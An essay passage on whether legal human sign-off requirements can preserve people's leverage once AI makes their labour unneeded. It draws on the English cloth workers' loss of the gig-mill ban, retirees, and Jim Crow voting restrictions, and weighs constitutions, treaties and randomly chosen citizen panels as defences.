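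Stocking makers in Nottinghamshire faced this problem in 1811. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes how a crowd broke about 50 knitting frames in March, after which the merchants who employed the knitters recommended a return to the old rates of pay. The agreement seems to have held over the summer but broke down in the autumn as trade worsened. The knitters smashed more frames and won new promises. Many merchants ignored those promises, and the knitters went back to smashing frames.

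A sign-off requirement can fail in the same way. Legislators may pass one while physicians could close hospitals by striking, then repeal it once AI could keep the hospitals open. Acemoglu and Robinson find that when political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, the result can be a "captured democracy", which holds elections but chooses economic rules that favour the elite. A sign-off requirement is an economic rule, so people who can no longer threaten an effective strike could lose it even if they still have the vote.

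### Shifting the burden to the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to protect people from another can leave them more dependent on the system that protects them. In their example, AI replaces most wages and the government uses the proceeds to support people. Citizens then depend on the government for their income, while the government no longer needs their taxes. The state now has to keep the economy responsive to people, but it has less reason to be responsive itself.

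Sign-off rules can likewise leave professionals dependent on the government. A physician whose skill is scarce can take it to another employer or country, but one who is needed only because of a licence depends on the government that issues it. That government can license more people, change the terms, or threaten to withdraw licences from those who refuse to cooperate. Such a physician may therefore be able to refuse a company but find it hard to refuse the state.

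Shifting the burden from households to the government can still make sense, because a government can bargain with a large AI company much more effectively. But something other than the sign-off rule then has to keep the government accountable.

### The cloth workers and the gig mill

In the early 1800s, English cloth workers tried to rely on a law that protected their work. Skilled men called shearmen, or croppers in Yorkshire, finished woven woollen cloth by raising its surface fibres and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. A gig mill did the raising with a rotating drum covered in teasels, which are prickly seed heads. Parliament had banned gig mills in 1551. Other Tudor laws limited the number of looms in one building and required a seven-year apprenticeship.

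The shearmen also had de facto power. In 1803 they earned about 12 shillings a week in Wiltshire, while weavers earned between 7s. 6d. and 10s. British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550* attributes the difference to the shearmen's control over who could enter their craft.

Clothiers, who organised production, had never entirely stopped using gig mills. In the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers began to use them on fine cloth, got a better finish and took trade from Wiltshire. Wiltshire clothiers followed, and in 1802 shearmen in Warminster went on strike in response. People also attacked a cart carrying cloth, and a mill burned down, according to the Tolpuddle Martyrs Museum. Many local people sympathised with the workers, and magistrates were reluctant to help the clothiers.

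Workers demanded that the authorities enforce the old laws, which factory owners called archaic, according to Calderdale Council in Yorkshire. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* adds that it was unclear whether the new machines were the ones Parliament had banned in Tudor times.

In 1803 Parliament temporarily suspended the laws. Like Utah's waivers, the suspension let employers ignore the laws without repealing them. In March 1806 an MP presented a petition from northern cloth workers that had come before the House of Commons three years running. The government proposed extending the suspension while it prepared new regulations, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

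A House of Commons committee then investigated. Yorkshire's small independent clothiers told it they feared that factories would reduce them to wage workers, and many petitioners wanted to keep the limit on looms and the apprenticeship rule. The *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) praised these clothiers but called their fears "wholly without foundation", at least for the present. The factories the committee examined made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 466,000 recorded in 1805. The committee added that even a real shift to factories would not have justified a law against it, because people had a right to use their capital as they chose.

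In 1809 Parliament repealed the gig-mill ban, the limit on looms and dozens of other provisions. Young people could still become apprentices, but nobody needed an apprenticeship to work in the woollen trade. Employers then installed more shearing frames, which mechanised the cutting as well. In February 1812 shearmen near Huddersfield began to smash the frames. By one count, fewer than a quarter of Yorkshire's 3,378 shearmen had full-time work in 1817.

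The shearmen lost the law's protection while they were still scarce and comparatively well paid. Their case is worse for sign-off rules than the circularity objection implies, because they had influence that didn't depend on the law and still couldn't keep its protection.

But they lacked the vote, which licence holders have today. A Yorkshire voter had to own freehold land worth at least 40 shillings, according to SBLHA's *Wyke Township poll for Knights of the Shire 1807*, a local history page. In the 1807 election, 23,007 men voted in a county of roughly 900,000 people. Trade unions were also illegal. So the case can't show that Parliament would still have repealed the laws if most of the people they protected had been voters.

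Some clothiers did have the vote, and the trade used its influence. ECPPEC's *Yorkshire 1807*, from an election history project at Newcastle University, reports that Henry Lascelles withdrew in 1806 because his views on regulating the wool trade had made him unpopular. He stood again in 1807 and lost by 187 votes to Lord Milton, whom much of the cloth trade supported. Two years later, Milton was one of three MPs who received permission to introduce the repeal bill. Electing a sympathetic MP did not preserve the law, though Milton may not have betrayed his supporters, since merchants and small clothiers had different interests from the croppers.

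In other ways the croppers were stronger than people in a fully automated economy would be. The government needed thousands of soldiers to stop the machine-breaking, and the mills that replaced the croppers still needed workers. British workers as a whole remained economically important and later won the vote and legal trade unions. No historical case shows what happens when a whole population stops being needed.

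### People who have stopped working

In rich countries, retired people keep their property, their pensions and the right to sue, although nobody needs their labour. They are a counterexample to premise 3, because people who stop working can still have influence through their savings and votes. Children are a counterexample to premise 2. They have neither votes nor much property, yet laws protect them, largely because adults care about them.

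Both groups, however, live among people who are still needed. Workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and a government that broke its promises to retirees would alarm the workers who pay its taxes. If a state needed nobody's labour or taxes, everyone of working age would be in the same position as retirees, with no working majority to support them. Affection would not disappear, but people's safety would depend on how much those who controlled the state cared about them.

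The comparison works better for retirees who live on investments, because dividends don't depend on anyone needing their labour. If citizens owned a large share of the AI companies, they would have an income and shareholder votes. But ownership is a legal right that the state has to enforce, and it may not preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so their history is also evidence that people can lose power and still keep the law's protection. That might be an acceptable future, but people would no longer have leverage.

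### Laws that are hard to change

Another reply to premise 2 is that laws can outlast the influence of the people they protect because they are hard to change. Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006) summarises several such explanations. Some arrangements persist because people have made investments that would lose their value if the arrangement changed. Others persist because everyone would have to switch at once, as with the QWERTY keyboard. Hospital software, insurance contracts and pharmacy checks are all designed for prescriptions from a licensed person, so even a company that wants to remove the physician has a lot to rebuild.

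Well-known rules also help people coordinate. If a government cancels an election, everyone can see that it has broken the rules and knows that others see it too. They can then protest or strike together without first agreeing on what counts as going too far.

In a state that no longer needs its citizens, these protections would be weaker. AI could rewrite the software and contracts, so having to replace them would delay a change more than prevent it. People could still agree that the government had gone too far, but a general strike would stop very little, and the government wouldn't need the taxes they might threaten to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

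Companies and officials might defend the legal system because they would still want courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property. But they can still repeal a particular sign-off rule by the proper procedure. Parliament lawfully repealed the cloth laws in 1809, and its committee had defended the factory owners by appealing to their property rights.

### The vote

In a modern democracy, an unemployed physician's vote counts as much as an AI executive's. The vote answers premise 3 better than savings do, because savings can run out. This also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote as a way to make concessions last.

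But voters may not want to keep a sign-off rule. Most American workers hold no licence, and they pay for other people's signatures through higher prices. California's voters repealed the full-crew law for trains in 1964, even though the railway workers it protected could vote. The public is more likely to defend something everyone shares, such as a guaranteed income or the right to a fair trial.

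Voting might also give people much less power in a state that needed neither their labour nor their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still make decisions in name but rely on AI for advice and for drafting and interpreting laws. Citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge the results, and the government would lose less by ignoring citizens. Governments have tied the right to vote to economic position before. Until 1918, Britain barred people who received poor relief from voting in parliamentary elections.

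In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson use the American South as their main example of economic institutions surviving political change. After the Civil War, the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. Southern states got around it with poll taxes, literacy tests and other restrictions, and white supremacists used violence. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

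The South still depended heavily on Black workers, so the case also counts against premise 1. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate without being ruined or killed. A signer who risks prison for refusing would be in a similar position, however necessary the signature was.

### Buying time

A sign-off rule might be worth having even if it eventually fails. Kulveit and colleagues think even stopgap limits on AI may be important steps towards something more durable. The aim would be to give people another source of influence before the rule disappears, which would make premise 3 false.

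Wiltshire's weavers showed that resistance can delay a machine for decades. Yorkshire weavers began to use the fly-shuttle, which made weaving faster, soon after 1760. Riots stopped an attempt to introduce it in Trowbridge in 1792, and most Wiltshire weavers had never seen one in 1803, according to British History Online. But the delay did little for their pay. The normal rate for weaving the best cloth seems to have stayed the same from 1738 to the end of the century, even though the cost of living rose greatly.

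Workers gain more from a delay if they use their temporary leverage to secure something lasting before it ends. Otherwise, they would be no better protected afterward than they were before. As long as a strike by physicians would close hospitals, physicians could demand stronger protection for voting rights, or shares in AI companies for the public. Once the state could manage without them, they would have nothing to offer in return.

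Signers might also use the time only to benefit themselves. America's railway firemen won job guarantees and severance pay, which helped them but gave later generations no new source of power. A rule that seems to be working may also make the public feel less urgency about building anything else.

### Finding the rule another defender

Relying on a rule for protection is less circular if someone whose power doesn't come from the rule has a reason to defend it. Legislators could try to arrange this through a constitution, a treaty or a wider choice of signers.

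Putting a rule in a constitution lets a minority defend it. Changing the US Constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the agreement of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block a repeal. This slows repeal but can't rule it out. The US, for example, added a ban on alcohol to its Constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

The main drawback of putting a sign-off rule in the Constitution is that mistakes become hard to correct. If AI became clearly safer than physicians at renewing prescriptions, patients would suffer avoidable harm until 38 states agreed to change the rule. It would make more sense to entrench a few rules whose purpose doesn't depend on human accuracy, such as a requirement that a human judge approve every prison sentence. Even then, someone has to enforce the text. Southern states evaded the Fifteenth Amendment for decades, until a civil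 rights movement with power of its own helped win the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The amendment gave Congress the authority to pass that law, so the text was still useful once people were strong enough to insist on it.

A treaty gives other governments a reason to defend the rule. If one country stopped requiring a human to approve the use of lethal force, for example, the others could restrict trade with it. Countries also have less fear of falling behind by keeping the rule when their rivals have accepted the same limit. The international rule on pilotless aircraft already gives each country a say over what others fly through its airspace.

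Treaties take years to negotiate, and a country that finds a mistake in one can't correct it alone. If a treaty required human sign-off, inspectors would struggle to verify that the review was real. Most treaties also let a country withdraw after giving notice. And if AI made citizens unnecessary in every major country at about the same time, their governments might be glad to end the treaty together.

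Spreading the power to sign across the population would give many more people a reason to defend the rule, but it would weaken signers' leverage, much of which comes from being scarce. If only 1,000 specialists could sign, each would have a strong bargaining position, but only those 1,000 people would have a personal stake in keeping the rule. If any adult could sign, every adult would have a stake, but a company could always find someone willing to sign.

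Random selection could solve much of this problem. Suppose a law required a panel of 12 people, chosen at random from all citizens, to approve certain government decisions, such as cutting off a large group's benefits. Only that panel could approve the decision, so the government couldn't look for a more obliging one. The law would have to bar the government from trying again with another panel, as prosecutors can when a grand jury refuses to indict.

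If a country of 240 million adults held two million panels a year, each person would serve about once a decade. At one day per panel and $200 per person, pay alone would cost $4.8 billion a year. Fewer panels would cost less, but most people would never serve and might not notice if the government abolished the panels. The panels would also delay urgent decisions, and members without training would miss many technical errors. They would be better at judging whether the government should do something than at checking whether its software had done it correctly.
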